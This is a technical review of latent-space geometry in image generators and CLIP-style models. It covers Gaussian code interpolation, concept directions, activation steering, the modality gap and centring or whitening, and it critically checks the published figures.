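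Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, trained each classifier only on clear cases, taken from the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. The table compares accuracy on held-out clear cases with accuracy on the 480,000 faces outside this selection.

| Attribute | Clear cases | Remaining faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 100.0% | 90.3% |
| Gender | 98.7% | 84.2% |
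| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 80.1% |
| Smile | 96.9% | 78.5% |
| Age | 97.9% | 75.3% |

The researchers suggest that the scoring network's mistakes on ambiguous faces lowered the second set of figures. A linear relation with some scatter would also produce the gap. If the age score is a linear function of n·z plus independent Gaussian scatter, and half of the faces count as old, an accuracy of 75.3% implies a correlation of about 0.71, so the projection accounts for roughly half of the variance in the score. The same relation would give about 99% accuracy on the top and bottom 2% of scores, close to the measured 97.9%. The direction does track apparent age, but the other half of the variance comes from other factors or from the scoring network's errors.

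### What the concentration bound supports

Shen and colleagues also used concentration of measure to argue for linear directions. They assumed that an attribute's score is proportional to n·z, the signed distance from the boundary, and proved that random codes tend to lie close to any such boundary. For a ≥ 1, d ≥ 4 and some positive constant c,

P(|n·z| ≤ 2a√(d/(d − 2))) ≥ (1 − 3e^(−cd))(1 − (2/a)e^(−a²/2)).

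They add that at d = 512, the probability of a distance greater than 5 is below one in a million. That is correct, but the bound is far too loose to prove it. With a = 2.5, the bound guarantees only that about 96% of codes lie within 5 units. The one-in-a-million figure follows instead from the exact distribution of n·z, which is a standard Gaussian in any number of dimensions.

High dimension therefore matters only when the distance to the boundary is compared with the length of the code. Most codes lie within 2 units of the boundary but more than 22 from the origin. A linear approximation is more plausible because it has to work only over this narrow range. It could still fail, because a score such as sin(10n·z) changes sign many times within 2 units. The bound also holds for every direction, including those with no meaning, so evidence for a particular direction has to come from the classifiers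 and the edits.

### Long edits and lost identity

Replacing z with z + αn changed pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses convincingly when the code stayed near the boundary. These edits even produced profile views, which were rare in the training photographs. Beyond a distance of about 5, the face no longer looked like the same person. Shen and colleagues argued that this was not evidence against the directions, because random sampling almost never produces such codes.

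The change in length cannot explain the loss of identity, because PGGAN rescales every code to a fixed length before using it. Rescaling also shrinks the part of the code perpendicular to n, but if a code starts at the boundary and moves 5 units, that part shrinks by only 2.4%, which is too little to explain the loss. Either the generator must respond nonlinearly over long distances, or n itself must carry some information about identity. Shen and colleagues attribute the loss to the linear assumption and suggest nonlinear edits.

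They also used a face-recognition network's features to measure how much ordinary edits changed a face's identity, on a scale from 0 to 1. In PGGAN, the change was 0.24 for smile and 0.61 for gender. StyleGAN, a later generator, first passes the Gaussian code z through a learned network to produce a second code, w, with no prescribed distribution. Edits to z are easier to analyse because its distribution is known, but editing w changed identity less for four of the five attributes. For age, for example, the change fell from 0.47 to 0.28, while for pose it rose from 0.41 to 0.46.

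For standard Gaussian codes z, the correlation between n₁·z and n₂·z equals the cosine between n₁ and n₂. Perpendicular directions therefore have independent readings without any need to choose an inner product, a choice that remains open for language models. When the age and gender directions overlapped, Shen and colleagues replaced the age direction n₁ with n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂, where n₂ is the gender direction. Ageing a face then barely changed its gender.

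### Linear and spherical interpolation

Interpolation produces the codes between two endpoints, for example to morph one face into another. White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, pointed out that the straight line between two Gaussian codes passes through lengths that the generator has almost never received. White proposed spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, which follows an arc:

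slerp(x₁, x₂; t) = [sin((1 − t)θ)/sin θ]·x₁ + [sin(tθ)/sin θ]·x₂,

where θ is the angle between x₁ and x₂ and t runs from 0 to 1. Two random codes are nearly perpendicular, so the weights are close to cos(90°t) and sin(90°t). Their squares add up to 1, which keeps the length typical all the way along. At the midpoint, slerp multiplies each code by 0.71 instead of 0.5.

Bodin, Stere and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Combinations of Latents in Generative Models*, measured the difference in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a diffusion model that starts from Gaussian noise and removes it in many steps. Running the steps backwards, called inversion, gives an approximate starting noise for an existing image. The researchers inverted photographs from 50 classes, interpolated between 1,250 same-class pairs, and checked whether a classifier still recognised the class. They also computed the Fréchet inception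 distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images is from a reference set.

| Interpolation method | Class recognised | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 3.9% | 199 |
| Spherical | 64.6% | 42.6 |
| Optimised path through typical lengths | 62.1% | 46.0 |
| Distribution-preserving combination | 67.4% | 38.9 |

Linear interpolation failed almost completely, as the length calculation predicts. However, *Latent Diffusion Model without Variational Autoencoder* (2025) describes a model that produced natural images even from linearly interpolated noise, which its developers credit to a smoother feature space. This was a visual test, without comparable error rates.

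### Typical length and high likelihood are not enough

A code can have the most likely length and still produce no recognisable image. Bodin and colleagues gave two generators a vector whose coordinates were all equal, scaled to that length, and both failed. Both worked when given an ordinary random code rescaled to the same length.

Likelihood does not identify the bad code either. The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on length, so the constant vector is as likely as any other vector of its length. The zero vector is the most likely code, with a density about e^18,432 times that of a typical code in the 36,864 dimensions of Stable Diffusion 2.1's noise, and it also fails.

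*Beyond Dataset Distillation* (2026) argues that a vector with a length near √d is very likely to be a Gaussian sample. The vector whose coordinates all equal 1 is a counterexample. Its length is √d, but its coordinates average 1, while a random code's coordinates average within a few multiples of 1/√d of 0. Its projection onto the direction (1, 1, …, 1)/√d is √d, or 22.6 at d = 512.

Every vector has a large projection onto its own direction, so the test is meaningful only if we choose the direction before seeing the code. We can choose the all-equal direction in advance because a generator can easily be sensitive to average brightness or colour. We can also use a concept direction if it comes from other images. So a projection of 5 onto "smile" is a warning sign, even though a projection of 22.6 onto the code's own direction is not.

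Bodin and colleagues recommend checking codes with standard normality tests, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of a code's coordinates with a bell curve. Some codes obtained by inverting photographs failed this test even though they reproduced the originals well. Excluding these codes avoided many poor interpolations.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't detect a change in the order of a code's coordinates. Sorting a random code's coordinates from smallest to largest turns noise into a smooth gradient without changing the code's length or its set of values. *StressDream* (2026), which optimises the noise of a video model, therefore combines a penalty on length with penalties on uneven variation and on patterns across frequencies. The test also wouldn't reliably detect the 5-unit edit at d = 512, which changes each coordinate by only 0.22 if n is spread evenly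 over them.

An image generator can produce the wrong picture even when its starting noise is drawn correctly from the Gaussian it was trained on. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some starting noises easily produce images that match the prompt, while others produce images that drift from it despite strong guidance.

### Restoring the distribution

Suppose x₁, …, x_K are independent codes from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and we choose weights w₁, …, w_K without looking at the codes. The combination y = Σwₖxₖ has mean Aμ and covariance BΣ, where A is the sum of the weights and B is the sum of their squares. Bodin and colleagues replace y with

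z = (1 − A/√B)μ + y/√B,

which has exactly the original mean and covariance. For the midpoint of two codes, A = 1 and B = ½. If μ = 0, the formula multiplies the midpoint by √2, which raises its typical length from 16 back to 22.6. For the average of K codes, it multiplies by √K. They prove that this is the optimal transport map between the two distributions, and they extend it to codes that are not Gaussian.

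When μ = 0, the method changes only the length of a linear combination. Length mattered a lot in Bodin and colleagues' results for averages of 3 to 25 codes. The classifier recognised the class in 0.3% of images from plain averages and 44.6% after rescaling them to length √d. Multiplying the averages by √K instead, which lets their length vary naturally, gave 46.3%.

The guarantee also depends on the original codes. Landolsi and Kahl (2025), in *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models*, averaged the codes of up to 96 inverted photographs and rescaled the result to the typical length. With many photographs, the images degenerated into artefacts because the codes shared a small offset. If each code is an offset b plus independent noise, averaging N codes shrinks the noise by a factor of √N but leaves b unchanged. Rescaling then multiplies the average by about √N,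 which restores the noise to its original size and enlarges b.

For example, an offset of 0.05 in every coordinate changes the length of a single code by about 0.1%. Averaging 64 codes and rescaling the result increases the offset to almost 0.4. Landolsi and Kahl subtracted the average value of each channel of the code, rescaled the remainder, and then added the average back unchanged. This greatly improved the images, though quality still fell for large N.

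None of these corrections applies directly to a concept edit. Adding αn to every code shifts the codes' average projection onto n from 0 to α, but any operation that preserves the distribution must keep that average at 0. Such an operation could exchange smiling and non-smiling codes, but it could not make every face smile more. Steering all codes the same way therefore changes their distribution, and the practical question is how large that change can be.

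### Input noise and internal layers

*The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) notes that researchers use "latent space" in diffusion models to mean the compressed image that the model denoises, the representation of the prompt, or the network's internal activations. Only the initial noise has a distribution chosen in advance. The internal activations are learned, change from one denoising step to the next, and consist of many vectors arranged over the image, so the calculations for Gaussian codes do not carry over to them.

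Many concept directions come from these internal layers. A popular one is h-space, the innermost layer of a U-Net, a network that compresses the noisy image and then expands it again. *FLUID* (2025) describes the usual edit, which adds a direction Δh to this layer at every denoising step. The model uses the edited layer to predict the clean image and the unedited layer to determine how to continue denoising.

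According to *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), linear classifiers can read gender, age and race from this kind of layer with high accuracy, and the accuracy improves as the image becomes cleaner. *CASL* (2026) notes that a larger edit strengthens the chosen attribute but often also changes identity, background or lighting. Large edits in GANs fail in much the same way, so this failure does not require a Gaussian input space.

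### Constant vectors that reproduce training

The best evidence for constant shifts in image generators comes from Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*. They studied image models that other groups had improved by reinforcement learning with rewards for legible text, correct composition or human preference. They froze each original model and added fixed vectors to its layers. The vectors differed by layer and by stage of denoising, but were the same for every prompt, image position and random seed. They used 188 vectors for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

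The researchers trained the vectors to match the improved model's predictions, without using any reward. In six image models, these vectors recovered 90–96% of the gain in reward. Vectors computed as the difference between the two models' mean activations recovered only 12–79%.

For human preference, the difference of means had roughly the right direction but was too short. Lengthening it to match the trained vectors raised its share of the gain from 61% to 79%, compared with 91% for the trained vectors. For legible text, its direction was wrong, since the trained vectors kept 96% of their effect without the part that lay along it. A difference of means matches average activations, but later layers respond nonlinearly, so it need not produce the right change in the output.

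A constant vector can improve every prompt because the network combines it with information about the prompt. Suppose a constant δ is added to the keys of all text tokens in an attention head of dimension d_h. For an image token with query q, this multiplies the odds of attending to text rather than to the image by exp(q·δ/√d_h). Since q depends on the image and the prompt, the effect of δ varies with both. When Meral and colleagues replaced the text keys and values available to image tokens with those from the original model, only 20.5% of the gain in legible text remained.

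These vectors contain 288,768 trained numbers, so they provide little evidence about whether any single direction represents a concept. They also reproduced the improved model's side effects. For one preference model, images for the same prompt became only about half as diverse as the original model's, as they did after reinforcement learning. Constant vectors were less effective at teaching a model new subjects. For six invented people, they recovered 68–83% of the gain in likeness from ordinary fine-tuning, and an input-dependent method with the same number of parameters did better.

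### Intermediate attributes in FLUX.1

Moving every image towards one goal is easier than moving an image through a sequence of states. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested such sequences in the image generator FLUX.1. They prompted for five ordered versions of each attribute, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily hair, and started all five images from the same noise. They compared the activations of the three intermediate versions with the straight line between the activations of the first and last.

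The intermediate versions lay well off the line. The researchers measured the share of each displacement perpendicular to the line and typically found values above 0.7. They conclude that at most 30% of the displacement lies along the line. If the measure is a ratio of lengths, as its name "residual norm" suggests, the 30% limit is too low. By Pythagoras' theorem, a residual of 0.7 leaves √(1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.71 of the length along the line.

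A large residual could come from points scattered around a straight path, so it does not by itself prove that the attribute follows a curve. Each phrase, such as "wavy" or "curly", may add something of its own, and in thousands of dimensions these additions rarely lie on a common line.

Butt and colleagues' alternative, KANSteer, learns a curve γ and a function e that gives an activation's position on it. To steer by α, it adds γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)) to the activation x, so the added vector depends on x. If γ is straight, this reduces to adding a constant vector. Linear steering tended to leave the original attribute unchanged and then jump to the final one, while KANSteer produced recognisable intermediate stages. In the one-step version of FLUX.1, FID fell from 47.9 with linear steering to 28.6 with KANSteer. The curve still left 47% of the activation changes unexplained, compared with 62%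 for linear steering.

Some of the improvement may have come from a better direction rather than from curvature. For curly hair, the predicted displacements had an average cosine of 0.88 with the real ones under KANSteer and only 0.20 under linear steering. But a straight line captured about 75% of the variation along KANSteer's curve, which suggests that a better-chosen line would have had a cosine far above 0.20.

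The extrapolation test also leaves unclear whether KANSteer benefits from its curve or from a better direction. When the researchers fitted both methods to only the first three stages, KANSteer reached the last two with an FID of 61.7, against 89.1 for linear steering. But outside the fitted range, the flexible part of KANSteer's curve vanishes and leaves γ(z) = SiLU(z)·w, where SiLU is a fixed scalar function and w is a fixed vector, so the path there is a straight line. Comparing KANSteer with linear steering along w would separate the two benefits.

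## Embedding geometry in image–text models

Editing a picture with a direction found in text requires a model that places images and texts in the same vector space. The best-known model of this type is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. Park and colleagues tested dual steering on MetaCLIP-2, a later model of the same type. Training determines how CLIP's vectors are distributed, as it does in a language model.

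### Matching by cosine

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Both produce vectors of the same dimension, which is 512 in the version called ViT-B/32. Training uses batches of images with their captions. If xⱼ and tⱼ are the vectors for image j and its caption, rescaled to length 1, the loss for the image is

−log [exp(xⱼ·tⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(xⱼ·tₖ/τ)], summed over all captions k in the batch.

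The temperature τ controls how much small differences in cosine affect the loss. A second loss compares each caption with all the images in the same way. Training therefore raises the cosine of each matching pair and lowers the cosines of the other pairs.

CLIP's loss compares images with captions but never two images or two captions, so it pushes vectors of the same kind apart only indirectly. Points that repel one another on a sphere tend to spread out evenly. If CLIP's vectors did so, unrelated items would have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√512 ≈ 0.044, and each image would lie close to its caption.

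### Two off-centre shells

In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2025) measured ViT-B/32's vectors before they were rescaled to length 1. They used the validation set of MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. The image and text vectors occupied separate regions, which is known as the modality gap. A linear classifier could tell images from captions without error using only two of the 512 coordinates.

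Neither the image embeddings nor the text embeddings are centred on the origin. The length of the average image vector is 0.94 times the typical distance of an image from that average, and the ratio for text is 1.03. Two unrelated images should therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.94²/(1 + 0.94²) ≈ 0.47, and two unrelated captions about 0.51.

After subtracting the image mean, Levi and Gilboa found that the image embeddings had an average length of 7.59, with a standard deviation of 0.44, or 5.8% of the average. For independent Gaussian coordinates with equal variance, the standard deviation would be 3.1% of the average. Levi and Gilboa describe each region as a tilted ellipsoidal shell because the coordinates are correlated and their variances differ widely.

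"Ellipsoidal" describes the covariance better than it describes the positions of individual points. Whitening turns the ellipsoid that the covariance defines into a sphere, so if the points lay close to that ellipsoid, their whitened lengths would be nearly equal. Instead, the relative spread of lengths for images rises to about 18%. The whitened shell is about six times as thick as a Gaussian one. Levi and Gilboa report eight to nine times because they take the standard deviation of a Gaussian vector's length to be 0.5, when it is about 0.71.

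They also define an item's conformity as its average cosine with all the other items of its kind. Conformity had a correlation of 0.9998 with the item's cosine to the mean vector. This correlation follows mostly from algebra, because the average of u·uₖ over unit vectors uₖ is exactly u·ū, where ū is their average. The only approximation comes from computing the mean before rescaling the vectors to unit length, and it works well because their lengths are similar. Using the cosine to the mean saves a lot of computation, but the correlation is not evidence about meaning.

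### Does the offset help training?

Suppose a batch contains two photographs of surfers. The loss treats each photograph's caption as wrong for the other, although each caption fits both. Levi and Gilboa argue that the offset limits how much such false negatives increase the loss. On an off-centre sphere, a vector near the mean direction is similar to most of the others, which is impossible on a sphere centred at the origin. The model can therefore place common scenes near the mean direction and distinctive ones further away. In their examples, high-conformity images showed common scenes, and low-conformity images showed unusual people or objects.

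They tested the argument by subtracting α times the image mean from every image vector, with α between −1 and 1, and recomputing the loss. Moving the image vectors towards the origin reduced the loss for correctly matched items and increased it for mismatched ones. The total loss was lowest near α = 0, which leaves the trained vectors unchanged. Shifting the text vectors, or both sets, gave the same result.

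We would expect a minimum at the trained position for anything that training can adjust. The test shows that the offset suits the rest of the finished model, but not that a model trained without an offset would be worse. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) describes a training loss that closes the gap and spreads the vectors over the whole sphere. It also cites an earlier finding that the gap exists before training and that the usual loss preserves it, so some of the offset may be left over from initialisation.

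### Clusters on a sphere

Because a mean and a covariance cannot describe clusters, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, whiten the vectors, rescale them to length 1 and fit a mixture of 500 clusters. Each cluster has a centre μ and a density proportional to exp(κμ·u), where u is the rescaled vector and a larger κ means a tighter cluster. They compare this mixture with a single Gaussian fitted to whitened vectors.

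| Test | Single Gaussian | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of common from rare captions by likelihood (ideal: 0.5) | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Foreign images accepted when the model accepts 95% of COCO images | 67.8% | 48.0% |
| The same, for COCO images of rare concepts | 75.1% | 33.5% |

The single Gaussian treats rare concepts as abnormal because they lie far from the centre, and the mixture largely avoids this. But Yu and colleagues used the COCO validation images both to fit the density and to test it on rare concepts. With about 5,000 images in 500 clusters, each cluster averages only ten images, so the mixture may have partly memorised them. The score for how well the clusters' keywords matched the captions also gives little reason to prefer 500 clusters, since it was 0.670 with 70 clusters and 0.673 with 500.

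The mixture is compatible with the two off-centre shells. Yu and colleagues treat images and texts separately and remove each set's mean and covariance before looking for clusters, so their model describes the structure that remains.

### Which differences cancel the offset

*Hide and Seek* (2026) models an image vector as m_I plus content and a text vector as m_T plus content, where m_I and m_T are the mean image and text vectors. Subtracting one text vector from another, or one image vector from another, therefore cancels the mean, as it does in a language model. But subtracting a text vector from an image vector leaves the whole gap m_I − m_T in the result.

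The gap can easily be larger than the concept vector. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured gap of 0.81 for CLIP on COCO. If the content differs by a vector of length 0.3, perpendicular to that gap, the image-minus-text vector has a cosine of only 0.35 with the concept and 0.94 with the gap. Two such vectors for unrelated concepts have a cosine of 0.88 with each other. Subtracting each modality's mean first avoids the problem, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) does this before comparing concept vectors from text with images.

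The direction from "cat" to "dog" could also differ between clusters, such as indoor and outdoor scenes, but clustering alone does not imply this. If each embedding is the sum of a vector for the animal and a vector for the setting, there are four clusters (indoor cats, outdoor cats, indoor dogs and outdoor dogs), and the cat-to-dog direction is the same in both settings.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, connect this additive structure to performance. They consider linear classifiers that are trained on some combinations of concepts, must work on all combinations, and must make the same predictions whichever valid training set is used. They prove that, under standard training, this requires each embedding vector to be a sum of one part per concept, with changes in different concepts perpendicular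 to each other. CLIP and two other model families had this structure only partly, and models with more of it generalised better to unseen combinations. A single direction should therefore transfer between clusters to some extent, but Yu and colleagues did not measure how much the directions vary.

### Adding vectors in retrieval and editing

Dhimoïla and colleagues measured how the text offset affects an edited vector on the FashionIQ benchmark, where the task is to find a garment from a photograph of a similar one and a caption describing the difference. The usual query is the sum of the image and caption vectors. This sum keeps the text offset because no second text vector is subtracted to cancel it.

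These queries were very unlike real images. For SigLIP 2, a simple distance threshold distinguished them from target images with 99% accuracy. Removing the caption's text-specific features, identified with a sparse autoencoder, lowered this accuracy to 61% but hardly improved retrieval. The average of recall at 10 and recall at 50 rose from 78.7% to 79.8%, and the gains across all six models ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. The image alone scored 68.3%, so adding the caption improved retrieval by about 10 points even though it moved the query away from the distribution of real images.

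This makes sense if the offset is nearly perpendicular to the differences between images, because it then adds almost the same amount to every candidate's score and leaves their order unchanged. A decoder that generates an image from the vector might be more sensitive to the offset, but FashionIQ does not test one.

Most evidence from editing embeddings involves images. *DOS* (2025) added the difference between the CLIP text vectors for "Arctic" and "Desert" to the prompt "A camel", and the generated background changed from desert to snow while the camel remained. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) edited CLIP image vectors by subtracting the average image vector for one concept and adding the average for another. Its test images were colour words printed in coloured ink, and the directions for words were stronger than those for ink colours.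 It measured success by similarity to text prompts, which shows that the edits changed how CLIP matched the images to text, but not that they would change a generated picture.

A single edit may also have several usable directions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compared its text-derived vectors for "smile" and "anime" with another method's vectors for the same edits and found cosine similarities close to zero.

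Centring did change one kind of edit, interpolation between two images. Levi and Gilboa subtracted a multiple of the image mean from two image vectors, interpolated between them along an arc, and added the same multiple back. They give no success rates, but in their examples the object or person stayed the same throughout, whereas ordinary spherical interpolation tended to produce different ones.

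### Centring as a change of threshold

Centring leaves the direction between two text vectors unchanged and only moves the threshold for classifying images along it. With text vectors t₁ and t₂ for two classes, a classifier assigns an image vector x to the first class when x·(t₁ − t₂) > 0. After centring, the condition is (x − m_I)·(t₁ − t₂) > 0, where m_I is the mean image vector, apart from the effects of rescaling. Whether the new threshold is better depends on the data.

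The measured effects of centring vary. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, found that it changed CLIP's accuracy by amounts ranging from −4.2 points on flowers to +4.1 points on satellite images. With a more generic prompt, the gain on satellite images was 15.3 points. *TowerBridge* (2026) reports that centring raised the share of captions for which the top-ranked image was correct from 71.0% to 73.7%, but lowered the share of images for which the top-ranked caption was correct from 73.2% to 69.1%. In remote sensing, *Beyond Templates* (2026) reports that centring only the texts improved text-to-image retrieval by more than 19% at best.

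The benefit of centring is clearest when a search ranks images and texts together. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced varying shares of a set of text documents with screenshots of the same text. The search score was 0.22 with only text and 0.36 with only screenshots, but 0.02 when 99% of the documents were screenshots, because the few remaining texts outranked the screenshots whether or not they were relevant. Centring made the score vary less with the share of screenshots, and on a benchmark of mixed documents it raised the score by up to 26 points out of 100.

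Other ways of closing the gap can do harm. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared four ways of altering autoencoder reconstructions of the vectors. The table gives the average change across six models, in percentage points.

| Change | Retrieval, LAION | Retrieval, COCO | Classification, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's mean | +1.0 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| Move both means to their midpoint | −8.4 | −11.1 | −2.5 |
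| Move both means to a random unit vector | −6.2 | −9.9 | −1.6 |
| Remove modality-specific features | −2.6 | −5.2 | +0.7 |

The first three changes make the means coincide, but the second and third leave a common offset c. If x and t are centred vectors, (x + c)·(t + c) contains the extra term t·c, which favours texts that point towards c regardless of the image. The last row shows that the abstract's claim that these features can be removed "without harming performance" is too strong for COCO.

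Sato and colleagues tested this kind of bias by moving the image and text means together and using the gap vector to predict which classes this would favor. Over ten datasets, the predicted bias toward each class had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of images the model then assigned to it. Subtracting the predicted bias from the scores made the predictions less concentrated in a few classes and usually recovered some of the lost accuracy. The loss therefore comes from scores shifting by different amounts for different classes, and a smaller gap does not guarantee better readings.

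### Whitening and discarded dimensions

Whitening also rescales the directions of variation, which could strengthen or weaken a concept. *LiteEmbed* (2026) found that the first principal component of CLIP's text vectors separated broad categories, such as cats and cars, while the fourth separated breeds of cat. If this pattern is general, whitening would give fine distinctions more weight relative to broad ones. This is an inference from the shape of the space rather than a measured effect on steering.

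*TowerBridge* removed the leading principal components after centring, which worsened COCO retrieval in every model tested. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) removed dimensions to reduce the gap in a larger CLIP model, and all six reported accuracies fell by 4 to 7 points. Moving the means instead lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. The discarded dimensions evidently carried information about content as well as modality.

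Yu and colleagues steered an image vector in whitened space. They changed its component along the centre of a "cat" cluster, kept its length fixed, reversed the whitening and decoded the result into a picture. Reducing the component removed the cat, and increasing it made the cat more prominent. This shows that a cluster centre can serve as a concept direction for at least one image. They did not compare this edit with edits along a difference of means or a random direction, or with the same edit without whitening, so it is unknown how much whitening contributed.
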